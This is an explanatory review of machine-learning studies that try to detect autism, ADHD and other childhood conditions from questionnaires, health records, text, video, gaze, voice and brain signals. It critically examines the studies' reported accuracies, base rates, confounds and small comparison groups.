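A companion paper by the same group, *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Shorten the Behavioral Diagnosis of Autism* (2012), cut a 93-item parent interview to seven questions and reported more than 99% accuracy. The validation data for this decision tree included only 17 people without autism, and the tree correctly classified nine of them as not having it.

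Two larger studies followed. *Testing the accuracy of an observation-based classifier for rapid detection of autism* (Duda, Kosmicki and Wall, 2014) ran the eight-item tree on 2,616 score sheets from five archives. *Searching for a minimal set of behaviors for autism detection* (Kosmicki, Sochat and colleagues, 2015) covered modules 2 and 3, for children who speak in phrases or fluently. The researchers started with all 28 items, removed the least useful one, retrained the model and repeated this until one item was left, then picked the smallest set that still performed well. The resulting models were a logistic regression with nine items for module 2 and, for module 3, a 12-item support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two groups.

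The table shows how well these models' predictions matched the ADOS result and the diagnoses clinicians had given some of the children. The last column is the accuracy of always answering "autism" for the same children.

| Model | Compared with | Autistic / not | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Always "autism" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1, 8 items | ADOS result | 2,333 / 283 | 97.7% | 77.4% | 95.5% | 89.2% |
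| Module 1, 8 items | Clinicians | 789 / 18 | 97.1% | 83.3% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| Module 2, 9 items | ADOS result | 1,089 / 66 | 98.8% | 89.4% | 98.3% | 94.3% |
| Module 2, 9 items | Clinicians | 618 / 35 | 98.4% | 88.6% | 97.9% | 94.6% |
| Module 3, 12 items | ADOS result | 1,924 / 214 | 97.7% | 97.2% | 97.7% | 90.0% |
| Module 3, 12 items | Clinicians | 1,568 / 175 | 99.1% | 70.9% | 96.3% | 90.0% |

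Measured against clinicians' diagnoses, the eight-item decision tree was slightly less accurate than labelling every child as autistic. It correctly classified 15 of the 18 children without autism, a specificity of 83.3%, but with so few children the true figure could be anywhere from about 61% to 94%. Of the 38 children it classified as not having autism, 23 did have it.

The module 3 model's specificity, the share of children off the spectrum whom it correctly identified, was 97% when measured against the ADOS formula's classifications but only 71% when measured against clinicians' diagnoses. Kosmicki and colleagues trained the model on ADOS results because more than half of the non-autistic people in their data had no recorded clinical diagnosis.

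The models were tested on hard cases, which counts in their favour. Most of the non-autistic children had come to the original research projects because somebody suspected autism or another delay. Duda and colleagues also found that 78% of the children the eight-item tree misclassified had totals close to zero, which they treat as a sign of low confidence, so a clinic could send children with such totals for a full assessment. But the studies are not fully independent, since they drew on the same few archives, and Wang and colleagues flag all three ADOS studies for possible overlap. Kosmicki and colleagues also disclose that Wall is the scientific founder of Cognoa, a company that develops digital tools for detecting developmental delay.

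### Would a shorter list save any time?

Critics of the 2012 papers re-ran the analyses on larger datasets and published their objections in 2015. Their most practical objection was that scoring eight ADOS items instead of 29 saves a little paperwork, but the child still has to do all ten activities. An examiner can score an item from behaviour at any point in the session, and the evidence that the scores are reliable comes from complete sessions. There was also no good evidence that an untrained person watching a child at home would produce scores that meant the same thing.

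Kosmicki and colleagues calculated from archived score sheets that their shorter lists would need only 10 of the 14 activities in module 2 and 8 of the 14 in module 3. They did not try the shorter sessions on children.

The critics also objected that Wall and colleagues had left out the middle category, autism spectrum, which is the hardest to tell apart from the others. In a dataset with 102 non-spectrum children, including this category lowered the balanced accuracy of the eight items from 94% to 83%, and that of all 29 items from 99% to 90%. The objection does not apply to the two later studies, which counted children in the middle category as autistic.

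The eight items carry a lot of information, but so do many other combinations, because the ADOS measures similar behaviour in several ways. When the critics retrained the same kind of tree on a newer download of Wall's main archive, it used nine items, only five of which were on the original list. A tree limited to the original eight had a balanced accuracy of 87%, while one limited to the 21 discarded items reached 95%. The archive had only 12 non-spectrum children, so that gap amounts to two of them being classified differently. In the better-balanced dataset, the two sets of items performed almost equally, at 94% and 95%.

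The critics' most fundamental objection was that the models were built to reproduce the ADOS result. The ADOS formula already gives that result without error, so a model can only match it or do worse. A model would be useful only if it saved time or predicted something better, such as an expert diagnosis.

Later work from Wall's group addressed several of these points. Levy, Duda and colleagues (2017), in *Sparsifying machine learning models identify stable subsets of predictive features*, used clinicians' diagnoses as labels wherever they could. They gave the smaller group more weight in training, measured AUC instead of accuracy, and held out a fifth of the data for a final test. Their models used ten items or fewer and reached AUCs of 0.93 for module 2 and 0.95 for module 3. Non-autistic children were still scarce, and the held-out data for module 2 would have contained only about 14 of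 them. *Mobile detection of autism through machine learning on home video* (2018) examined scoring outside the clinic.

*Identifying predictive features of autism spectrum disorders in a clinical sample* (2020) has a better comparison group. It covers 673 adolescents and adults who came to ordinary clinics with suspected autism, 288 of whom turned out to have another diagnosis or none. Five items from module 4, the ADOS version for older adolescents and adults, performed about as well as the full ADOS. This makes it more plausible that a short list of items can work, though the scores again came from full sessions.

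### Health records

Models that use existing records are attractive for screening whole populations because they require no new forms or extra appointments. Two of the largest studies looked at Israel's well-baby clinics, where nurses check children's growth and milestones from birth to age six.

*A Prediction Model of Autism Spectrum Diagnosis from Well-Baby Electronic Data* (Ben-Sasson, Guedalia and colleagues, 2024) used the records of about 776,000 children born from 2014 to 2019. The researchers gave their boosted trees only information from before the age of two and counted only autism diagnoses made after that age, so that the model could not pick up traces of an existing diagnosis. The 59 inputs included birth weight, growth, the mother's age, parents' concerns and milestones such as saying more than ten words, building a tower of cubes and giving a kiss.

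In threefold cross-validation, the model had an AUC of 0.86, a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 81%. It flagged 144,632 children, nearly a fifth of the total. Of those flagged, 874 had a recorded autism diagnosis, or about one in 165. That is four times the rate in the whole group, but following up every flagged child would mean many unnecessary follow-ups. Part of the model's performance came from boys being more likely to have a diagnosis, and among boys alone the AUC was 0.82.

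The labels are a serious weakness. Only 1,163 children (0.15%) had a recorded autism diagnosis after age two, although Ben-Sasson and colleagues cite Israeli rates of 1% at ages two to three and 2% at ages four to five. Most of the autistic children were therefore probably in the comparison group, and some apparent false alarms were probably correct. The researchers also excluded children whose only diagnosis was intellectual disability or global developmental delay, because they wanted to find the children nurses miss. This makes the task easier than in a clinic that sees everyone.

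*Early Prediction of Autistic Spectrum Disorder Using Developmental Surveillance Data* (Amit, Bilu and colleagues, 2024) had a better source of labels in benefit payments. Israel's National Insurance Institute pays an allowance for autistic children, which gives families a strong reason to register a diagnosis. The researchers linked these payments to clinic records and identified autism in 1.55% of 1.19 million children, about ten times the share in the other study. They trained boosted trees on 80% of the children and tested them on the rest.

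Using everything known by 24 months, the model had an AUC of 0.84. Other versions show where that came from:

- With only family background and birth information, the AUC was 0.67.
- With the concerns and referrals of parents and nurses added, it was 0.78.
- With milestone results, the child's sex, and the mother's age and education, it was 0.83.

The detailed milestone results contained information missing from the nurses' own summaries. Prediction at six to nine months was poor, and the milestone model did no better than one based on background and birth information.

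With the threshold set for 95% specificity, the full model had a sensitivity of 48%. In 10,000 children with the same rate of autism, it would flag about 75 of the 155 autistic children and 492 others. Amit and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the M-CHAT, a widely used parent questionnaire for toddlers, had a sensitivity of 40% at the same specificity. The two tests were not used on the same children, so this is weak evidence that the model is better. But it suggests that screening from routine records can work about as well as a special questionnaire.

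The model was much more precise at the top of its ranking, where 78% of the highest-scoring 0.1% of children had autism. This figure is probably inflated because the researchers excluded children under four unless they already had an autism record, which removed far more unaffected children than autistic ones.

They also left out babies born at 33 weeks or earlier. *Early developmental trajectory phenotypes for risk stratification of autism spectrum disorder* (2025) covers very preterm children. Its model used three facts known at birth and seven developmental scores up to 24 months, and had a sensitivity of 64%.

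*Identification of newborns at risk for autism using electronic medical records* (2020) tested whether autism could be predicted from parents' records alone. The records covered the backgrounds, illnesses and prescriptions of the parents of 1,397 autistic children and 94,741 other children. The average AUC was 0.71 and the average sensitivity was 30%. More complex models did no better than logistic regression, which suggests that the information in the records limited accuracy.

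*Machine Learning Prediction of Autism Spectrum Disorder From a Minimal Set* (2024) reports the highest AUC among these studies, 0.895, but its sample is very different from the others. It used boosted trees and 28 medical and background questions on 30,660 people from SPARK, a US research project that recruits autistic people and their families. Exactly half of the participants had autism, so the share of correct flags would be far lower in the general population. The participants were also almost nine years old on average. Parents who already know that their child is autistic may remember late first words more readily than other parents do, and this difference can raise the model's measured accuracy.

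### ADHD, conduct and emotional problems

Research on ADHD relies even more on questionnaires. In *Predicting ADHD in Children and Adolescents With Artificial Intelligence*, Ameri, Salmanizadeh and colleagues (2025) reviewed 42 studies that aimed to estimate the risk of ADHD before a clinical diagnosis, 28 of which used questionnaires from parents or teachers. In the 27 studies that compared several models, random forests performed best most often, followed by logistic regression. The best-performing models had an average accuracy of about 85%.

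That average is hard to interpret without knowing what proportion of the participants had ADHD. In a group with the current US rate of 11.7%, always answering "no ADHD" would be about 88% accurate. The studies had between 24 and 238,696 participants and used between 6 and 39,160 inputs. Thirty relied on ordinary cross-validation, and seven did not report how they had checked their models. Only eight included people with other conditions such as autism, anxiety or oppositional defiant disorder, so most did not test the distinctions that clinicians find difficult. The evidence is also somewhat circular, since clinicians rely on parents' and teachers' accounts when they diagnose ADHD.

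For conduct disorder, Lena Chan and colleagues tried to look two years ahead. Their study, which Neuroscience News' *Machine Learning Predicts Conduct Disorder in Kids* describes, used data on 2,368 children aged nine or ten from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study, a large US project that follows children as they grow up. A neural network combined three kinds of information:

- **Social:** family income, aggression at home and how closely parents kept track of the child.
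- **Psychological:** test results and symptoms, including those of ADHD and oppositional defiant disorder.
- **Biological:** measures of how brain regions work together, taken from scans at rest.

The network predicted with 91.18% accuracy which children would have a diagnosis two years later, and it did better with all three kinds of information than with any one of them.

Whether 91% accuracy is impressive depends on how many of the children developed conduct disorder. If the share was near the WHO's worldwide estimate of 3.3% for ages 10 to 14, predicting that no child would develop it would have been about 97% accurate. If the researchers had selected a group in which the disorder was common, 91% could be a strong result. It also matters how much the brain data improved accuracy, because each child would need a scan. Symptoms of ADHD and oppositional defiant disorder were among the strongest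 psychological predictors, and a clinician can ask about those in a few minutes.

Studies of emotional problems often combine them with behavioural ones. Xu Zong and colleagues, in a study reported in Neuroscience News' *AI Links Early Life Risks to Behavioral Challenges at Age Five*, used a survey of nearly 6,000 UK children to rank 14 factors from pregnancy and early infancy by how much each helped to predict difficulties at age five. Lack of breastfeeding, low birth weight and smoking in pregnancy ranked highest. Smoking was more predictive for boys, and fussiness in infancy for girls.

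Such a ranking does not show how well the model would identify individual children, or that changing a factor would help. Mothers who smoke in pregnancy may differ from other mothers in income, stress or their own mental health, and any of these could affect the child. Zong recommends more investment in preventive care during pregnancy. That may be sensible, but it needs evidence from studies that can separate causes from predictors.

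### Reading notes, transcripts and posts

The simplest way to turn text into numbers is to count words. Each document becomes a row of counts, with a column for every word or short phrase, and a tree or regression can use these counts as it would use questionnaire answers. *Development of a Machine Learning Algorithm for the Surveillance of Autism* (Maenner, Yeargin-Allsopp and colleagues, 2016) applied this method to the network that produces the US autism prevalence figures. Clinicians in the network read children's developmental evaluations and judge whether each child meets the criteria for autism, and the growing number of documents was straining them. The researchers trained a random forest on the words and phrases in 5,396 evaluations of 1,162 children in Georgia, of whom 601 met the criteria.

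This task differs from noticing autism early, since someone had already examined these children and recorded what they saw, often because they suspected a problem. A model that recognises those descriptions can save human readers time, but it cannot find a child whom nobody has assessed. Wang and colleagues excluded this kind of surveillance from their review for a similar reason.

Counting words also loses their order and context. "He points to show interest" and "he does not point to show interest" share most of their words but mean opposite things. Abbreviations can be ambiguous too. Ben-Sasson and colleagues found 553 of their autism cases by searching clinic notes for keywords and had to check the matches by hand, partly because "ASD" can also stand for atrial septal defect, a hole in the heart.

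Language models handle context better. In outline, they work like this:

1. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. It replaces each token with a long list of numbers that the model learned from a huge collection of text. Words with similar uses have similar lists.
3. Through many layers, the model adjusts each token's numbers according to the tokens around it. After this step, "point" has different numbers when "does not" comes before it.
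4. A final layer, often much like a logistic regression, turns the result into a score. Researchers train it on texts with known labels.

Researchers using a chat model can skip the training in step 4. They paste in a transcript, describe the diagnostic criteria and ask for a judgement. This is quick, but the answer may change with the wording of the request, so for a fair test they have to finalise the wording before anyone sees the results.

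The kind of text matters as much as the choice of model. A clinical note may contain the clinician's suspicions, and an interview transcript includes the interviewer's questions. If interviewers ask more follow-up questions when they suspect depression, a model could score well from those questions without using the young person's answers. Parents' own descriptions avoid some of this problem. *Risk Assessment for Parents Who Suspect Their Child Has Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Ben-Sasson, Robins and Yom-Tov, 2018) applied automated text analysis to the concerns that 115 parents wrote online about children aged 16 to 30 months. All of these parents were already worried, and 57% had a family history of autism, so they were far from typical of parents in general.

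Social media posts offer much more text, and researchers have used them mainly to look for depression. *Machine Learning Approaches for Mental Illness Detection on Social Media* (Cao, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 studies, which were not specific to young people. Possible signs of depression include frequent use of "I" and "me" and many negative words. Nearly two-thirds of the studies used Twitter, more than 90% used English, and about 80% selected users or posts in ways that could not produce a representative sample. Teenagers who mostly share videos, or who write in another language, may express distress differently.

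Cao and colleagues also found basic technical faults in the studies. Only 23% dealt explicitly with features such as negation, so many models may have confused "I'm not happy" with "I'm happy". About 17% did not properly separate training data from test data. Nine studies used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and the search for studies ended in July 2024. The results are therefore a poor guide to how well current chat models can analyse a teenager's words.

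## Detection from video, gaze, voice and brain signals

Questionnaires and health records contain only what somebody noticed about a child and wrote down. Much of the appeal of cameras, microphones and electrodes is that they record the child directly. But the recordings also reflect the lighting, the adult in the room and how tired the child was. If any of these differ between the children with a disorder and the comparison group, a model can learn that difference instead of signs of the disorder.

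### From a recording to one answer

Suppose the clinic in the invented study also films each of its 100 children playing with an adult for ten minutes. Researchers would typically process the films like this:

1. The camera records 30 frames a second, which gives 18,000 images per child.
2. Software cleans the recording. It finds the child's face, ignores the adult's and drops frames in which the child has turned away.
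3. It cuts the rest into segments of, say, five seconds, up to 120 per child.
4. For each segment it calculates features, such as how long the child looked at the adult and how much the child's head moved. Alternatively, a neural network takes in the images and learns its own features.
5. A model gives each segment a score between 0 and 1.
6. A fixed rule combines the segment scores into one answer about the child.

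*Application of data fusion for automated detection of children* (Khare, March and colleagues, 2023) describes much the same sequence for brain, heart and muscle signals. Cleaning these signals means filtering out electrical noise and artefacts such as blinks.

The rule for combining segment scores into a result for each child strongly affects accuracy. If a model wrongly flagged 5% of the segments from children without autism, and these errors were independent, a rule that flags a child after one flagged segment would give a child with 120 segments a 99.8% chance of a false alarm. Requiring more than half of the segments to be flagged would almost eliminate false alarms, but it would miss autistic children who show signs only occasionally. Many researchers average the segment scores and choose a threshold for the average.

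Cutting up the films produces as many as 12,000 segments, but they come from only 100 children. Segments from one child show the same face and room, so if some are in the training data and others are in the test data, a model can score well just by recognising the child.

### Support vector machines and convolutional networks

A support vector machine works on features that researchers have chosen. Suppose they choose gaze, measured as the number of tenths of the session the child spent looking at the adult, and head movement, scored from 0 to 10. Each child is then a point on a graph. If one straight line can separate the two groups, many others usually can too, and the support vector machine picks the line with the widest empty strip around it.

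Say that the autistic child nearest to the other group has a gaze of 4 and a movement score of 4, and that the nearest child without autism has 6 and 2. If everyone else is farther from the line, the best line runs midway between these two children. The formula is:

score = 1 + 0.5 × movement − 0.5 × gaze

The autistic child scores 1, the other child scores −1, and the line is where the score is 0. A new child with a gaze of 3 and a movement score of 5 would score 2, so the model would flag that child. The strip is 2.83 units wide, which is the distance between the two nearest children. Those two children alone determine the line, and the method is named after such points, called "support vectors". Real groups overlap, so the method allows some children to fall on the wrong side, with a penalty that researchers set. It can also draw curved boundaries.

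A convolutional network can work directly from an image's pixels. Its basic part is a filter, a small grid of weights that slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the results. For example, a filter with the weights −1 and 1 turns a row of pixels with brightness 10, 10, 10, 200 and 200 into 0, 0, 190 and 0, so it responds only to the edge between dark and light.

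Training determines these weights. A second layer of filters slides across the outputs of the first and can respond to combinations of edges, such as the outline of an eye. After more layers, the network may respond to a whole expression. A final layer turns the result into a score. For video, researchers often add a recurrent network, which carries information from one frame to the next. The same method works on sound or brain signals, with filters that slide along time instead of across a picture.

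Unlike a support vector machine, which can use only the features somebody chose to measure, a convolutional network can pick up patterns that nobody anticipated, including irrelevant ones in the background. If a hospital filmed the autistic children in one room and the others in a second, the network could separate the groups by the furniture, much as networks trained on the Kaggle face photographs may have learned picture style. One remedy is to reduce each person to a moving stick figure before training, which removes clothes and background. Kojovic and colleagues did this in 2021 with recordings of ADOS sessions, cut into five-second pieces. The camera angle and the examiner's behaviour can still affect how the child appears to move.

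### Faces and gaze

Sun, McEwan and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for tracking social behaviours and supporting an autism spectrum disorder*, reviewed studies of autistic people interacting with another person, a robot or an on-screen character. They started with 40,570 records and kept 38 studies. Eighteen aimed to recognise a behaviour, such as eye contact or a response to the child's name. The other 20 tried to tell autistic people from typically developing people, but only seven of those had the figures needed for a meta-analysis, even after the reviewers wrote to authors for missing data.

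The seven studies drew on just five groups of participants:

- toddlers in China, whose mothers amused them for two minutes without touching them and then kept a still face for one minute
- children aged 6 to 13 in a structured conversation
- six-month-old babies facing a parent, only six of them in the autism group
- young children in recorded ADOS sessions
- German adults in a simulated conversation

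Sun and colleagues report 383 autistic participants in total, but the group sizes in their table add up to about 270 if each person is counted once.

Their main result is a diagnostic odds ratio, which compresses a 2 × 2 table into one number:

diagnostic odds ratio = (true positives × true negatives) / (false positives × false negatives)

In the invented study, the model flagged 32 of the 40 autistic children and 6 of the 60 other children. The odds of being flagged were therefore 32 to 8 (4 to 1) for autistic children and 6 to 54 (1 to 9) for the others. The diagnostic odds ratio is the first odds divided by the second, or (32 × 54) / (6 × 8) = 36. A test that cannot tell the two groups apart has a ratio of 1.

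Sun and colleagues' pooled odds ratio was 15.9 (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 53.1). A separate calculation gave a sensitivity of 76.9%, a specificity of 81.7% and an AUC of 0.862. The odds ratio alone does not show which kind of error a test makes more often. A test with 50% sensitivity and 94% specificity would also have an odds ratio of about 16, but it would miss half of the autistic children.

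The ratio also depends heavily on how the reviewers handled studies that tried many combinations of features and models. The seven studies reported 32 sets of results in total.

| Results used | Diagnostic odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best result from each group | 59.0 | 10.9–319.3 |
| All 32 results, allowing for shared participants | 15.9 | 4.8–53.1 |
| One combined result for each group | 6.2 | 1.4–28.0 |

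The first row shows how much reporting only the best models can inflate a field's results. The middle row is the fairest single summary, but the groups differed so much that it is a poor guide to what the next study will find. Sun and colleagues calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the true ratio for a new, similar study is expected to fall. It ran from 0.69, which is slightly worse than chance, to 367, which is nearly perfect.

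In the review, models that used facial features did better than models that used only head position. Support vector machines did better than convolutional networks, but the type of model made no clear difference overall. With five groups, these comparisons are fragile, because groups that differ in their model also differ in task, ages and country. For example, according to the abstract, accuracy was higher in unstructured play, but according to the discussion, still-face tasks and conversations gave more stable results than play between parent and child.

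Age is a likely source of error in the still-face studies. The autistic toddlers were 1.64 years old on average and the others 1.37, a gap of about three months at an age when behaviour changes quickly. The autism group also had a higher share of boys. Every comparison group in the pooled studies was typically developing, so the results do not show whether a model can tell autism from language delay or ADHD.

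Gaze studies often use an eye tracker, which shines infrared light at the eyes and uses the reflections to work out where on a screen a child is looking. Typical features are how long the child looks at faces and how their gaze moves between a person and a toy. *AI-assisted early screening, diagnosis, and intervention for autism in young children*, a 2025 review, reports accuracies from 80.5% to 98.33% for studies combining eye tracking with deep learning. Results can be much weaker in less controlled conditions. A study by Varma and colleagues, included by Sun and colleagues, used gaze patterns from home videos of a social game and reached only 60%.

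Gaze also varies for reasons unrelated to autism. A bored or sleepy child looks away from the whole screen, including any faces. Glasses and poor calibration can shift the recorded gaze point from a face to the object beside it. Even real differences in social attention may be present in only some autistic children. Perochon, Di Martino and colleagues (2023), in *Early detection of autism using digital behavioral phenotyping*, cite a test of one eye-tracking measure on 1,863 children aged 12 to 48 months, which had a specificity of 98% but a sensitivity of 17%. Regulators have since authorised some eye-tracking devices for use in autism assessment, but the low sensitivity of that single measure supports recording several behaviours at once.

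### A tablet app for toddlers

Perochon and colleagues did this with SenseToKnow, a Duke University app that needs only a tablet's front camera and touchscreen. They tested it on 475 children aged 17 to 36 months at four primary care clinics. Of these, 49 had autism and 98 had a developmental or language delay without autism. The researchers classed the other 328 as neurotypical.

The child sat on a parent's lap, about 60 centimetres from the tablet, and watched short films. Some showed a person on one side of the screen and a toy on the other. An examiner standing behind the child called their name three times, and afterwards the child played a bubble-popping game. The session took about ten minutes.

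Software located 49 points on the child's face in every frame and estimated where the child's head and eyes were pointing. From these measurements and the touches on the screen, it calculated 23 features, including the share of time spent looking at the person, the delay before the child turned on hearing their name, blink rate, and how closely the child's gaze followed two people taking turns to speak. The researchers trained boosted trees with fivefold cross-validation and repeated the process 1,000 times. Each child's score was the share of repetitions that flagged that child, and a score near the middle meant that small changes in the training data changed the result.

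| Autistic children compared with | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotypical children | 0.90 | 87.8% | 80.8% |
| All other children | 0.86 | 81.6% | 80.5% |
| Children with developmental or language delay | 0.83 | 80.1% | 74.6% |

The modest drop in the last row is encouraging, because most studies never attempt that comparison. But the autistic children were on average almost four months older than the neurotypical children, and more of them were boys (78% against 52%). Neither difference seems to explain the result, since the AUC stayed between 0.90 and 0.95 within three narrower age bands and was 0.89 for girls and 0.90 for boys.

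The model's decision trees treated a missing feature as information, so refusing to play the game could alone change a child's score. In the researchers' analysis, missing features accounted for about 5% of the model's predictions.

Psychologists who did not know the app's results assessed children whose M-CHAT score was above the cut-off or whose parents or doctors had concerns. For the rest, the researchers relied on health records up to age four. Adding the M-CHAT to the app raised the AUC to 0.97, but this figure is inflated because the M-CHAT had helped decide which children got a full assessment, and children almost had to have a negative result to be classed as neurotypical. More convincingly, the app flagged all nine autistic children whose M-CHAT result was negative.

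Perochon and colleagues compare the app's positive predictive value, 40.6%, with the 14.6% reported for the M-CHAT in a study of more than 25,000 children. The comparison favours the app because 13% of the children used to calculate its value had autism. When the researchers recalculated the app's value for a population in which 2% of children have autism, it fell to 8.8%. At that prevalence, the app would raise more false alarms per autistic child found than the M-CHAT did in the larger study, but it would find a much larger share of the autistic children (88% against 39%).

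The app also wrongly flagged 13 of 28 neurotypical Black children, compared with only 44 of 255 white children. Because the sample of Black children was so small, the true specificity for them could be anywhere from about 36% to 71%, and it is unclear from the study whether the camera, the features or chance was responsible for the difference. *AI-Enabled Technologies and Biomarker Analysis for the Early Identification of Autism*, a review from December 2025, nevertheless describes the app's performance as consistent across racial groups, which is roughly true of sensitivity but not of specificity.

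In a later study, parents ran the app at home on their own iPhones and iPads. *Validation of a Mobile App for Remote Autism Screening in Toddlers* (Krishnappa Babu, Di Martino and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUC of 0.92, a sensitivity of 83.0% and a specificity of 93.3% for 620 toddlers. Accuracy was similar on phones and tablets, so the result is less likely to depend on one camera. Clinicians diagnosed autism in 188 of the toddlers (30%), so the positive predictive value of 84.3% would be lower among toddlers in general, where autism is less common.

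A larger test of the finished device is under way. Tundra Space's *SenseToKnow Autism Screening Device Validation Study*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes a double-blind study of 350 children aged 16 to 36 months. The trial began in July 2023, was still recruiting in March 2026 and should finish in December 2027.

### Movement

Head movement was the most informative single type of behaviour in the tablet study. A model that used only head movement had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.90 for all the features together. The app measures the speed and acceleration of points on the face, and how complex the movement is, meaning how unpredictable it is over several time scales. The small, irregular adjustments of a child following a story are more complex than steady rocking, which is easy to predict.

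*Prediction of autistic tendencies at 18 months of age* reports an analysis of ordinary video of four-month-old babies moving freely, without markers on their bodies. Earlier work had found less variable movement and greater acceleration in babies later diagnosed with a neurodevelopmental disorder. The new study linked movement at four months to autistic tendencies at 18 months, which do not amount to a diagnosis. The paper describes these findings as preliminary.

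Restlessness is one of the main signs of ADHD, so measuring movement may help detect it. Aikat, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Digital phenotyping captures autism-associated behaviors in preschool- and school-age autistic children*, tested the Duke app on 183 children aged three to eight: 53 with autism, 48 with ADHD, 41 with both and 41 with neither. The children with ADHD moved their heads more than neurotypical children did, at an average rate of 1.37 against 0.87, and pressed harder on the screen. Head movement differed between these two groups during films without people, but hardly at all during films with people.

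In a model that included age and both diagnoses, autism was associated with 21 of the 23 features after correction for multiple testing, and ADHD with none. No feature separated autistic children with ADHD from autistic children without it. Aikat and colleagues conclude that their findings do not support using the app to detect or monitor ADHD. The study did not classify individual children, so it cannot show how accurately the app would identify autistic children in a mixed group.

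Researchers have to control many other influences. In this study, children on stimulants stopped taking them 24 hours beforehand, because medication can change both attention and movement. The researchers required most frames to show a clearly detected face, turned less than 35 degrees from the camera and 60 to 80 centimetres away. They also adjusted for age, which strongly affected some features. Among neurotypical children, for instance, older children made much shorter touches on the screen.

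The analysis did not adjust for cognitive development, although the average developmental quotient was 116 in the neurotypical group and 83 in the group with autism alone. Some of the apparent effect of autism could therefore come from general developmental level. Several features were also unstable. When children repeated the session, usually about a week later, the reliability of head-movement complexity was 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but that of touch force was only 0.25. Aikat, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) had earlier tested the app on 149 children in the same age range, 104 of them autistic, but included no group with ADHD alone.

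### Voice

To analyse a voice, software cuts the recording into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds and measures each one. Pitch is how many times a second the vocal folds vibrate, often near 300 for a young child. Other features describe loudness, the balance of high and low frequencies, and the length of pauses. A single slice means little, so researchers summarise the slices over a sentence or a session. In these summaries, a flat voice has little variation in pitch and hesitant speech has many long pauses.

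In autism research, voice has mostly been studied as an addition to video. The still-face study combined the toddlers' sounds with their facial expressions and head movements, and the German studies of adults added voice to face and gaze. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, models based on voice did not differ clearly from models based on the face. The comparison included so few groups that this is weak evidence that the two are equally good.

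There is even less evidence on emotional problems in young people. Khare and colleagues found nine studies of depression and seven of anxiety that used body or brain signals, and some of the depression studies also used the voice. They also describe a speech-based model for post-traumatic stress disorder with an accuracy of 98.25%. All the datasets on that disorder were private, so other researchers cannot easily check the figure.

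One anxiety study in the review combined eye movements with electrical signals from the brain. Eye movements alone gave an accuracy of 51.13% and brain signals alone gave 57.47%, but together they reached 82.7%. If the two signals provided independent evidence, we would expect a combined accuracy of about 58%. The large gain must come from a relationship between the signals or from a model that fitted its data too closely, and only a test on new people could show which of these is the cause.

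Voices differ for many ordinary reasons. Pitch falls as children grow, sharply for boys in adolescence, so groups of different ages will sound different. A cold, an echoing room or a cheap microphone changes the balance of frequencies. Accent and first language affect rhythm and pitch. An autistic child with a language delay may sound different from other children because of the delay. If the software does not separate the speakers properly, the model may also analyse the speech of the adult, who may talk differently to a child with obvious difficulties.

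### Electrical signals from the brain

Electroencephalography (EEG) records small voltage changes through electrodes placed at standard positions on the scalp. It is cheap and portable, and it tracks brain activity millisecond by millisecond. Software usually splits the signal into rhythms by frequency and measures the strength of each. It can also measure how irregular the signal is and how closely the rhythms at two electrodes match.

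Khare and colleagues reviewed 117 studies of nine disorders in children and adolescents, published between late 2012 and late 2022. EEG was by far the most common signal. Across the 31 autism studies, accuracy ranged from 68% to 100%. Among the 29 ADHD studies, the best result was 99.95% on one public dataset, while accuracy on another, with 144 people, was 83%. This gap suggests that the recordings and the way researchers tested the models affect accuracy at least as much as ADHD does.

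Researchers also reuse a small number of datasets. Khare and colleagues found only seven public EEG datasets, covering five of the nine disorders, and 14 of the 17 schizophrenia studies analysed the same dataset. When many teams try many models on the same few recordings, some will do very well by luck, and journals are most likely to publish those results.

Muscles and eyes produce much stronger electrical signals than the brain does. A restless child blinks, frowns and shifts, so a model may detect ADHD from muscle activity left in the recording after cleaning. Brain rhythms also speed up with age and slow with drowsiness, and medication can change them. If a clinic records its patients in the morning and healthy volunteers after school, a model could tell the groups apart by tiredness alone.

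### Brain scans and functional connectivity

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood flow, which rises in active parts of the brain. In a resting-state scan the child only has to lie still, so children who could not manage a complicated task can take part. The scan records how the signal from each brain region rises and falls over several minutes.

Functional connectivity is how closely activity in two brain regions rises and falls together, usually expressed as a correlation. The correlation is close to 1 if the regions move in step and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A high correlation does not prove that a nerve pathway joins them, since both may be responding to a third region. With 200 regions there are 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs, each of which becomes a feature. A study of a few hundred children therefore has far more features than children, and some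 pairs will appear to separate the groups by chance.

Head motion is the best-known source of false differences. When a child moves, the signal changes in many brain regions at once, which systematically alters the correlations between them. Children with ADHD tend to move more, so a model may detect movement rather than ADHD. Excluding the scans with the most movement reduces the problem but also removes some of the most hyperactive children.

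Differences between scanners cause a similar problem. Hospitals use different machines and settings, which affect the noise in the signal and therefore the correlations. This matters more when hospitals scan different mixes of children, as they do in pooled datasets. In the best-known ADHD collection, Washington University in St. Louis contributed 61 people, none of whom had ADHD. A model that recognised that scanner could label all 61 correctly without learning anything about the disorder.

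#### The ADHD-200 competition

That collection came out of a push for open data. Brain imaging studies had usually been small, but the 1000 Functional Connectomes Project had shown that researchers could pool resting-state scans of healthy people from around the world. Eight sites then did the same for ADHD. *The ADHD-200 Consortium* (2012) describes the March 2011 release of scans from 776 people aged 7 to 21, 285 of whom had ADHD. In July the consortium released another 197 scans, withheld the diagnoses and invited anyone to predict them.

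Entrants had to choose between typical development and two types of ADHD, one mainly inattentive and the other both inattentive and hyperactive. A correct answer earned one point, and recognising ADHD but naming the wrong type earned half a point. Fifty teams said they would take part and 21 submitted predictions.

Their average accuracy was 49.8%, with 54.1% for sites whose scans were in the training data and 40.2% for new sites. The consortium considered the overall average well above chance, which it put at between 33% and 38.75%. A tougher baseline is to always answer "no ADHD", which would have been right for 55% of the 171 people in the test whose diagnoses the consortium later released.

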